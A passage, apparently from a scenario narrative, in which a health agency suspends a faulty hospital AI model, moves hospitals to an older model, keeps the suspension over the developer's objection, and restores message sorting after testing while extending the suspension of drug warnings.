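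At 6 p.m. the agency's duty officer gives both companies the order. The plan allows two hours to start the older model, and both companies have switched by 8:30. Twelve hospitals that skipped the exercise cannot connect to the replacement and spend the night working by hand.

On Saturday the developer argues that the testers misread the logs and asks to restore the service. The agency listens but keeps the suspension, because it has the authority to decide. On Sunday its testers find a milder form of the same fault in the older model, which neither author had planned for. The duty officer keeps the older model running but has pharmacists check every drug combination themselves. By Monday afternoon the repaired model has passed the agency's test for sorting messages but failed the one for drug warnings, so at 6 p.m. the agency restores message sorting and extends the suspension of drug warnings.
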